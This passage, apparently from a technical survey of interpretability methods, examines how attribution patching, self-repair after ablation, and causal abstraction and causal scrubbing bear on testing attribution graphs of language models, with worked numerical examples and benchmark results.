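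The other cause is cancellation. If a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. Overstating the indirect part by 10% reduces the estimate to 0.1. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Like influence in an attribution graph, this average doesn't estimate the net effect. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to choose which components to patch exactly, starting with those that have the largest estimates.

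Zhang and Wang report that their correction reduced the median error for heads in Pythia-410M by 77%, while AtP\* reduced it by only 34%. This comparison is poor evidence against AtP\*. They had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of both its parts differs from the original. They also patched the outputs of heads, where AtP\*'s fix for saturated attention doesn't apply.

Integrated gradients along the patch addresses curvature in general. When it moves one component at a time, its estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but each component needs its own series of backward passes. With ten steps, the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 passes per prompt. EAP-IG needs only one series because it moves all components together, but each component's score then includes its interactions with the others.

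Taking a single gradient halfway along the patch also removes the quadratic term. In the example with the wrong sign, the slope at $a = 1.25$ is −2, which gives exactly $-2 \times 1.5 = -3$. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that midpoint gradients came close to the exact effect at the last internal state before the output. Gradients from the starting point were off by about twice as much, in the opposite direction. This ratio is expected because their test sets contain every pair of prompts in both directions. Averaging the two starting-point gradients is the trapezoid rule, whose leading error is −2 times that of the midpoint rule. For a patch in only one direction, the starting-point estimate keeps the quadratic term and can be much less accurate.

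To avoid the misleading gradients of saturated units, relevance propagation replaces the gradients through nonlinear operations in the backward pass with coefficients chosen to divide up the output. RelP is the closest of these methods to an attribution graph because it freezes nonlinearities. A related method, GIM, changes the gradient through attention so that it doesn't systematically underestimate effects. For the heads with the largest effects, Zhang and Wang found GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM is meant to find sets of connections that reproduce the model's behavior, not to estimate each head's effect.

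### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests that second goal. A method ranks a model's components or the connections between them. The benchmark then keeps the highest-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, $F(k)$, when it keeps a proportion $k$ of the components. Arora and colleagues, who developed the neuron graphs with RelP, give the benchmark's two scores as

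$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(k)\right| dk$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better, but the two metrics can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that work against the answer. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 at every size has a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while one with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size has a lower CPR of 0.9 but a much better CMD of 0.1.

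The leading entry in September 2026 used trained scores rather than gradient estimates. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a score for each component so that circuits of every size preserve the model's answer. The method's average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. An average this far above 1 means that the circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) confirms this with a comparison on CMD. Its values for twelve combinations of model and task imply an average CMD of about 0.92 for the Matryoshka circuits and 0.24 for its own. The Matryoshka paper acknowledges that CPR rewards such exaggeration. It also notes that large circuits dominate the score and that even a random ranking gets about 0.25.

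Among gradient-based methods, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction beat both plain attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG had by far the highest CPR, 3.29 compared with 1.28 for plain attribution patching, but a worse CMD.

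The benchmark also shows that gradient estimates tend to fail on whole MLP blocks, which attribution graphs replace with transcoder features. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did but disagreed with it about MLP blocks, while exact patching gave rankings closer to Matryoshka's. Zhang and Wang similarly found a median error of 5% for heads and 46% for MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

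### Tests on sparse features

Most of these measurements are for heads, neurons or whole layers, but Zhang and Wang also tested sparse autoencoder features at two layers of GPT-2 Small. On 50 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, they compared the estimated and exact effects of about 2,500 features per layer. With plain attribution patching, the correlation was 0.9996 at one layer and 0.9999 at the other. This may be partly because a single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is a small change. A few features with large effects can dominate such a correlation, but the estimates were very accurate here.

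In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) got a very different result for autoencoder features in the same model. They trained two small classifiers, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict the sentiment of movie reviews from the features at layer 7. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to attribute the classifiers' outputs to features. Then they changed features inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

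For the classifier with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods detectably predicted the direction of those effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found the features the language model uses.

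The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that had changed from random others with a score (AUROC) of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.52. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the edits usually had an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The score may also be low simply because the deleted word's features are mostly inactive in the edited sentence, which leaves an attribution computed on that sentence little to assign to them. Attribution graphs also miss features that are inactive on the prompt.

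The attributions in this experiment explain the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't test first-order estimates of effects in GPT-2. A feature can be informative about sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between two words. For the linear classifier, all three methods give identical attributions with no approximation error, yet these correlated at only 0.26 with the size of the effects in GPT-2 and at about zero with their direction. Zhang and Wang took their gradients through GPT-2 itself. The contrast suggests that the choice of function to differentiate matters more than the choice of attribution formula, though the two studies used different tasks and each tested only one small model.

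### What carries over to attribution graphs

Any nonlinearity along an edge in an attribution graph is frozen, so the edge's quadratic term is zero. Its reliability score would therefore always be zero, even if the edge predicted the original model's response badly. The error comes from the frozen parts and the thresholds, where second derivatives can't detect it.

Freezing the attention weight changes the error in the example with the wrong sign. At $a = 0.5$ the attention weight is 0.75, so the frozen edge is $8 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 3$, or 6 per unit of activation.

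| New value of $a$ | Actual change in the logit | Attribution patching | Frozen edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.36 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | +6 | +9 |

As the change gets smaller, the relative error of attribution patching approaches zero, while the frozen edge still overstates the effect by about half. But the frozen edge gives the exact effect of removing the source, because a head can't carry anything from a source whose activation is zero. Setting features to zero is therefore a favorable test for this kind of edge. The same test is unfavorable for a feature that only changes where heads attend, where the frozen edge is zero and the gradient may not be.

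The result for autoencoder features suggests that the linear approximation causes little error when a single feature changes by an ordinary amount. If so, it probably explains less of the shortfall in Ameisen and colleagues' rank correlation, which was 0.72 between influence and measured effects, than the thresholds, the frozen parts, the transcoder and the use of unsigned influence do. One test would be to compare the signed sum of a feature's paths to the output with a gradient taken through the original model, which requires one more backward pass. A large difference would show where freezing or the transcoder had changed the answer. None of the measurements here are for transcoder features, so the accuracy of that gradient would need checking first.

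Strong interventions would still be a problem for first-order estimates. Setting a feature's activation $a$ to zero changes it by $-a$, while multiplying it by a steering factor of −5 changes it by $-6a$. The estimate then grows by a factor of 6, the quadratic error by 36 and the bound on the remainder by 216. Near-perfect estimates for ordinary patches are therefore weak evidence of accuracy at the large steering factors that researchers often use to test attribution graphs.

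## Ablation experiments in which the model compensates

Removing a component can change what other components do. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later head adds nothing. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one starts to add 2, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it is one reason a graph with accurate contributions can fail to predict the effect of an ablation.

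### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these two quantities by treating the network as a causal model. The prompt determines every activation, and an intervention overrides one of them. Let $z$ be a component's normal value, $z'$ its value after the intervention, and $m$ the normal values of all other components. Let $M(z')$ be the values that the others take when they can respond. The total and direct effects on an output $Y$ are

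$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(z', M(z')) - Y(z, m), \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$

Removing the head in the example has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of −1. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is 2 here.

The total effect can also be the larger of the two, as it was for the "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen removed.

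An edge from a feature to an output logit represents the feature's direct effect within the local replacement model, including any effect that frozen attention heads carry from earlier positions. The direct effects that McGrath and colleagues measured run only along the residual stream at the last position.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first discovered self-repair by accident in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while looking for the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses in the Mary-and-John task. They changed only the direct path from each head to the output and found three heads that did the most to promote "Mary". These "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it.

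To check for other copies, the researchers removed all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. The researchers repeated the search in the altered model and found that other heads had taken over. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these eight resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favored the wrong name, and one tracked the subjects of clauses.

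A search of the intact model would have missed the backup role of these heads. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test of whether a circuit is complete, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compare the results. If two parallel mechanisms can each do the task, a circuit containing only one of them fails this test, because removing that mechanism breaks the circuit but not the whole model. Their circuit, which included the backup heads, passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the model's normal lead for the right name.

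Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

### From whole layers to single heads

That model was a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer.

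They expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal also deprives later layers of input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In the examples they plot, removing one attention layer made another attention layer a little further on contribute more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the removal they lowered it less.

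Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and MLPs produced almost all of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate for smaller ablations on ordinary text. They removed individual attention heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and did similar experiments on other models. Many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect on average, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads with sizable direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the total effect. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

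Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is tolerable when the goal is to find circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their importance. Borderline components are more likely to end up on the wrong side of the cutoff. Predicting the size of an effect is more demanding, and an average repair rate won't help much because the rate varies widely between tokens.

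### How backups take over

One possible explanation for backup heads is that several heads can perform the same task, and the earliest usually does it first. Its output then acts as a signal that keeps later heads from repeating the task. If a researcher removes the early head, that signal disappears and the later heads perform the task. Rushing and Nanda found support for this idea when they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The explanation doesn't seem to cover every head, though, since the researchers' impression was that the model does not compensate for the removal of induction heads, which continue earlier patterns.

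*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup response grew as more heads were removed. A second experiment kept the retrieval heads but cut their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads then hardly responded, or contributed slightly less. Whatever triggers them must therefore reach them partly by other routes, so a weak direct connection between two components doesn't rule out that one backs up the other.

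### Later layers that stop suppressing

A model can also compensate for an ablation without any other component starting to promote the answer. Suppose a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Under Rushing and Nanda's definition, the self-repair is 0.7.

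They found many neurons of this kind in the last MLP layers of four models. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

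*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair generally reflects opposition already present in the unaltered model. It tests this in four instruction-tuned models and on the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. It also argues that the compensating components found so far are all in late layers because the usual measurements become less reliable further from the output.

Layers often suppress the output of earlier layers in normal runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output strengthened the next layer's opposition, and reducing it weakened the opposition roughly in proportion.

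When the earlier layer's output was removed entirely, the similarity often became positive, especially in early layers. This suggests that the next layer partly replaced the missing output, because one would expect a similarity near zero if it had only stopped opposing that output. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state and that a separate mechanism may be responsible. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this correction between neighboring layers, so the correction can't explain all self-repair.

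They also suggest that this compensation may be why researchers have to amplify features so much to change a model's behavior. This is plausible, but their experiments scaled the outputs of whole layers, and the model might not compensate in the same way when only one feature is scaled.

### Normalization

Normalization can compensate for the removal of a component even when no head or neuron changes its output. Suppose one component contributes 4 to a logit, the others contribute 6, and the final normalization divides the total by 10, the size of the residual stream, so the logit is 1.0. Removing the first component leaves 6, which would give a logit of 0.6 if the denominator stayed at 10. But if the removal also shrinks the residual stream to 8, the logit is 0.75.

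Rushing and Nanda describe this with a formula. If $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after the removal, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\mathrm{DE}$$

where DE is the direct effect with the old denominator. In the example this is $0.25 \times 1.0 + 1.25 \times (-0.4) = -0.25$. The remaining components now count for more, which offsets 0.15 of the 0.4 that the component contributed. If the residual stream had shrunk to 5, the logit would have risen to 1.2, and a component that helped the answer would have seemed to hurt it.

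The denominator usually does shrink. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the denominator shrank 91% of the time when the researchers replaced the head's output with one from another text, and every time when they set the output to zero. Across many layers and models, normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The researchers treat this average as a rough indication, partly because they limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100%, which hides cases where normalization made the loss worse. In their summary, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity from the direct effect.

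*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the normalization layers from GPT-2 models. In an original model, estimates of the attention heads' direct effects that froze the final normalization denominator differed from the measured effects by an average of 49% of the typical effect size. Without normalization, the estimates were exact. Freezing the denominator can therefore cause a large error even when no later component responds.

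This kind of repair is a side effect of arithmetic, and Rushing and Nanda warn that other cases may be side effects of putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested a version of this concern in an image model. It compared removing a block with making random changes of the same size at the same place, and found that compensation in that model depended on what the block had computed, not just on the size of the change.

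### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like these. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. This test fails when an event has more than one sufficient cause. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match when one match would be enough. If either one had not dropped a match, the fire would still have happened, yet it seems wrong to say that neither caused it. This is overdetermination, and the saturating OR is its counterpart in a network.

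In preemption, only one of the possible causes produces the effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, although the breaking didn't depend on it. Lewis therefore held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, and counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the effect.

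*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. They most closely match early preemption, in which the first cause also keeps the backup from starting. Philosophers often draw early preemption as a diagram of neurons that excite and inhibit one another, as *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

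Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that Halpern's modified version tests a candidate cause by changing it, and that some other variables can be held at their actual values during the test. If the outcome then does not occur, the candidate counts as a cause, provided it contains no unnecessary parts.

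The head that contributes 3 passes this test. Suppose the wrong answer would lead by 1 without either head. In the normal run, the right answer leads by 2.

| Intervention | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Remove the head and let the backup respond | 1 |
| Remove the head and hold the backup at its actual value, 0 | −1 |

When the head is ablated, the backup compensates and the model still gives the right answer, so the answer doesn't depend on the head. But ablating the head while holding the backup at its pre-ablation value changes the answer, which makes the head an actual cause. Direct effects are measured with the same intervention, so freezing the rest of the network is a recognized way to identify what caused an outcome, not just a convenience.

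Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't help with overdetermination. The other match was actually burning, so keeping it lit and removing the first still leaves a fire. Under the modified definition, the two matches together are the cause, and each is only part of it. To find such pairs in a network, researchers have to remove components together.

Mueller argues that ablating one component at a time therefore systematically misses causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly warns that unchanged behavior after an intervention doesn't show that a component had no role. In cases of preemption, Mueller thinks simple ablation would find the main component but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, as in the experiments above. A perfect backup would hide the main component too, and finding that component would require measuring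 its direct effect.

The proposed remedies are to ablate the components already found and search again, and to activate components that are normally inactive. Mueller also acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of parallel causes usually add up. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later found in GPT-2 Small come closer, but that model is small.

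Mueller's other concern is that dependence isn't always transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder. Readers of an attribution graph can make the same mistake if they follow one path edge by edge and ignore other paths with the opposite sign. Mueller recommends treating each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects, unless all of the influence has to pass through the intermediate node.

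### Which number is right

Researchers disagree about whether contribution or the effect of removal better measures a component's importance. The case for contribution is that an explanation should describe what happened. Just as Billy's rock never touched the bottle, a backup head that added nothing played no part in how the model reached its answer. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a natural approach to preemption along these lines, which is to ask whether the outcome would depend on the cause if one ignored the backup process.

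One reason to judge a head's importance by removing it is that people usually want to know what would change the model's behavior. If someone deletes a head to stop an unwanted answer and a backup produces the same answer, the deletion hasn't worked. A claim that the model depends on a head is also easier to check, because the original model can run without that head.

Rushing and Nanda consider an attention head that has a large direct effect on the output, but whose ablation the model fully compensates for. They ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The answer depends partly on how the model compensates.

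| Mechanism | Contribution | Drop on removal | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 1 | The backup adds 2 only after the removal |
| Suppression | 1 | 0.3 | A neuron was already subtracting 0.7 |
| Normalization | 0.4 | 0.25 | The other contributions rise from 0.6 to 0.75 |

With a backup, the contribution of 3 is a fair description of the normal run, because the extra 2 exists only in the altered one. With suppression, the neuron cancels 0.7 of the head's contribution during the normal run, so reporting a contribution of 1 without mentioning that neuron would exaggerate the head's role. The net value of 0.3 is better both for describing the normal run and for predicting the effect of removing the head. With normalization, 0.4 is the right number for dividing up the logit, and 0.25 is right for predicting the effect of a removal.

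*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that ordinary gradients underestimate a component's importance because they include the compensation from normalization, and it freezes the normalization denominator to exclude that compensation. The ordinary gradient is too low as a measure of the component's contribution, but it is right to include the compensation when predicting how the model responds to a small change.

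### Compensation missing from the graph

An attribution graph can represent suppression if the suppressing feature is active. In the example with the head and the neuron, a source feature in place of the head would have a direct edge of 1 and an indirect path worth −0.7. Their sum would correctly predict a drop of 0.3 when the feature is ablated.

Backups are harder to represent because they are usually inactive. Suppose feature F and its backup, feature G, each add their activation to the answer's logit when active. F has an activation of 3. G receives 2 from elsewhere and −3 from F, so its preactivation is −1, which is below its threshold of zero, and it stays inactive. The table shows what happens as F gets weaker.

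| Activation of F | Activation of G | Actual drop in the logit | Drop expected from F's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The edge's prediction is exact until G switches on, after which the logit stops falling. The default graph omits G, but adding it would not change the predicted drop of 3, because an inactive feature's edge to the output is zero. The local replacement model would switch G on, provided the transcoder had learned such a feature.

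Ameisen and colleagues recognize that initially inactive components could dampen the effect of a perturbation. They suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would find G. This search is difficult because a large dictionary has tens of millions of inactive features, and a backup may become active only after researchers remove several features together.

Freezing attention hides other backups, such as a head that takes over by attending more strongly to "Mary". Validation experiments that also freeze attention can't reveal these backups, and constrained patching prevents the MLPs in its range from compensating. Such an experiment could therefore confirm a predicted logit drop of 3 even though the same removal would lower the logit by only 1 in a normal run.

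These experiments generally let normalization change in response to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing it to keep the model closer to its normal state. Freezing it makes sense for measuring contributions, but it removes one of the responses that determine what the model would do.

McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. The later experiments were on heads, neurons and layers, and Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen when they compared influence with ablation effects, so neither settles the question. A more direct test would remove the same feature from the original model three times, first with attention and normalization frozen, then with only attention frozen, and finally with neither frozen. The difference between the first two runs would measure compensation from normalization, and the difference between the last two would measure what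 attention adds. Any compensation in the first run would have to come from the MLPs, where one could look for features that had become active.

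## Testing a graph by swapping activations between inputs

Swapping in a feature's value from another prompt can show how the rest of the model uses that value, whereas removing the feature can show only that the model depends on it. If some features represent the US state that a prompt is about, replacing their values with those from a prompt about another state should change the answer to fit the other state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory of such tests. It treats an explanation as a small causal model that should respond to interventions the same way as the network it explains.

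### Two causal models and a map

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a function for each variable that computes it from the others. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and Geiger and colleagues call it the low-level model, $L$. The high-level model, $H$, is the proposed explanation and has a few variables that people can understand.

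An alignment connects the two models. It gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables and a rule for translating their values, and it can leave some low-level variables out. Let $\tau$ translate a state of the network into values of the high-level variables, and let $\omega$ translate an intervention on the network into one on the explanation. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ if

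$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate, where $L_i$ and $H_{\omega(i)}$ are the states of the two models after the intervention. On the left, one intervenes in the network and then translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and carries it out in the explanation.

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define an approximate version. Its score depends on the chosen measure of similarity between the two results, the probability distribution over interventions, and the statistic, such as the average, used to summarize the similarities.

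### An arithmetic example

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some internal variables to the values they take on another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each either 0 or 1, and someone proposes that it first computes $S = x + y$, stores $S$ in a hidden unit $h$, and then adds $z$. The table compares two networks that always add correctly, with $(1, 0, 0)$ as the base and $(0, 1, 1)$ as the source.

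| | Output on the base | Value taken from the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis: $S = x + y$, output $S + z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 1: $h = x + y$, output $h + z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network 2: $h = y + z$, output $x + h$ | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the hypothesis give the same output. The 8 inputs give 64 combinations of base and source. Network 1 matches the hypothesis on all 64, and Network 2 matches it on 24, or 37.5%. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, which is 100% for both networks.

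We can also show that the hypothesis is wrong about Network 2 without any swaps. The inputs $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$ both give $h = 1$, but $S$ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, so $S$ cannot be computed from $h$.

The number of combinations in a complete check grows quickly. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to judge whether two pairs of shapes are both equal or both unequal. The network has 81 possible inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable therefore gives 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources gives 531,441. They could check every combination, but with a language model researchers can only test a sample.

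### Choosing the replacement value

Many ablation experiments replace activations with zero, but zero may not correspond to anything in the explanation. For example, Network 1 could store the sum as $h = 5 + x + y$ and subtract 5 at the end, so that $h$ is 5, 6 or 7 on real inputs. Setting $h$ to zero would then make the output $z - 5$, a negative number that no input produces, and no value of $S$ in the hypothesis would correspond to this state. A value of $h$ taken from a real input always corresponds to the value of $S$ on that input.

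Averages can have the same problem. Suppose $h$ is 1 or −1 equally often, depending on a detail that is irrelevant to the task, and the rest of the network uses only $h^2$. The average of $h is 0, so replacing $h$ with either its average or zero changes $h^2$ from 1 to 0 and may damage the output. A value from another input leaves $h^2$ at 1. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, argues for using real values for this reason. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no relevant information about the input, whereas zero ablation is closer to testing whether the network would work just as well without the component.

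Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, still replace a component's activation with a constant, but choose the constant that harms the model's performance least. This avoids some of the arbitrary damage, though the best constant may still be a value that the component never takes. Another approach is to train the model to handle missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct text in which a mask token had replaced some of the tokens, so masked text is normal input for that model. The mask token is therefore a suitable replacement for input tokens, but transcoder features have no trained value that means "unknown".

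The objection to setting activations to zero is weaker for a single transcoder feature, which is inactive on most tokens anyway, than for a whole group of features. Setting every "Texas" feature to zero while the "Dallas" features stay active creates a combination that the model may never reach on its own. Negative activations, which many circuit-tracing experiments use, don't occur on any input. Swaps can also create unusual combinations, such as "Dallas" with "California", but the values in each swapped group occur together on some prompt.

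### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts from the same kind of hypothesis, a simple graph matched to parts of the network, but makes only the replacements that should leave the behavior unchanged. It works backwards from the output:

1. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, the algorithm replaces its activation with the one from a random input.
2. If the hypothesis gives the component a role, the algorithm picks a random input on which the corresponding high-level variable has the same value, and uses the activation from that input.
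3. It repeats both steps for everything that feeds into the component, so a single run can combine activations from many inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a network checks whether the first or the second of three numbers exceeds 3. The first number exceeds 3 in both $(5, 6, 7)$ and $(8, 0, 4)$, so the activation that represents the check on that number should be interchangeable between the two inputs. The third number should never matter, so it can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well after these swaps as before.

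Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis scored 100% if scrubbing left performance intact and 0% if performance fell to the level of shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the researchers' hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the full version, which was more specific, scored 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters would permit no real replacements and so would pass trivially.

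The method also showed that a popular account of induction heads was too simple. In a two-layer model, the basic account recovered only 35% of the performance on text where induction is likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86% by adding more routes for information to the account, including letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. In the arithmetic example, scrubbing would swap $h$ only between inputs with the same $x + y$, whereas an interchange intervention also checks that swapping in a different sum produces the right new output. Scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same replacements.

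One of the method's developers later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field. The developer thought few others adopted the method partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that hypotheses about some very small models had held up well. The low scores are a reason for caution about attribution graphs, which researchers usually check with far fewer replacements at a time.

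### Turning a graph into a testable hypothesis

Testing an attribution graph in this way first requires deciding what its variables are. The most literal choice is to make each feature a variable whose value is its activation. The local replacement model is then already a high-level causal model, in which each feature is a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a threshold. It makes predictions for a single prompt, under any intervention on its features. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both this model and the original and compared the changes, they were in effect testing approximate abstraction, with cosine similarity and squared error as the measures. The agreement was fairly good one layer after the perturbation and declined in later layers.

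Translating activations into features is already approximate. Geiger and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder would be an exact change of coordinates if it reconstructed activations perfectly, which never happens in practice. Transcoders fit the theory less well because they predict an MLP's output from its input, rather than translating one set of activations into features and back.

People usually group a graph's features, though, and interpret the groups as variables, such as "the state", with values such as Texas and California. An attribution graph from one prompt contains much less information about a model made of such variables. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Texas" and "capital" contribute to "say Austin". These contributions would be the same whether changing the state to California would make the language model answer "Sacramento",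 leave its answer at "Austin", or make it produce nonsense.

| Part of the hypothesis | In the Dallas graph | What a researcher has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | groups of active features, such as "Texas" | features for other states, and the layers and positions where they act |
| Values | one activation for each feature | which activations count as Texas, California and so on |
| Functions | contributions on this prompt | the answer for every combination of state and question |
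| Inputs and interventions | one prompt | a set of prompts and the swaps between them |

The size of the groups also matters. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson target, but naming crimson as the cause would wrongly suggest that the bird wouldn't peck at scarlet. Similarly, "Dallas" is too narrow a cause of "Austin" if "Houston" would have led to the same answer. Swapping the state features between prompts about Dallas and Houston should therefore change nothing.

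With the hypothesis complete, one can swap a group $G$ of transcoder features by editing the MLP outputs of the base run:

$$y^{\ell} \;\longrightarrow\; y^{\ell} + \sum_{s \in G} \left(a_s^{\text{source}} - a_s^{\text{base}}\right) d_s^{\ell}$$

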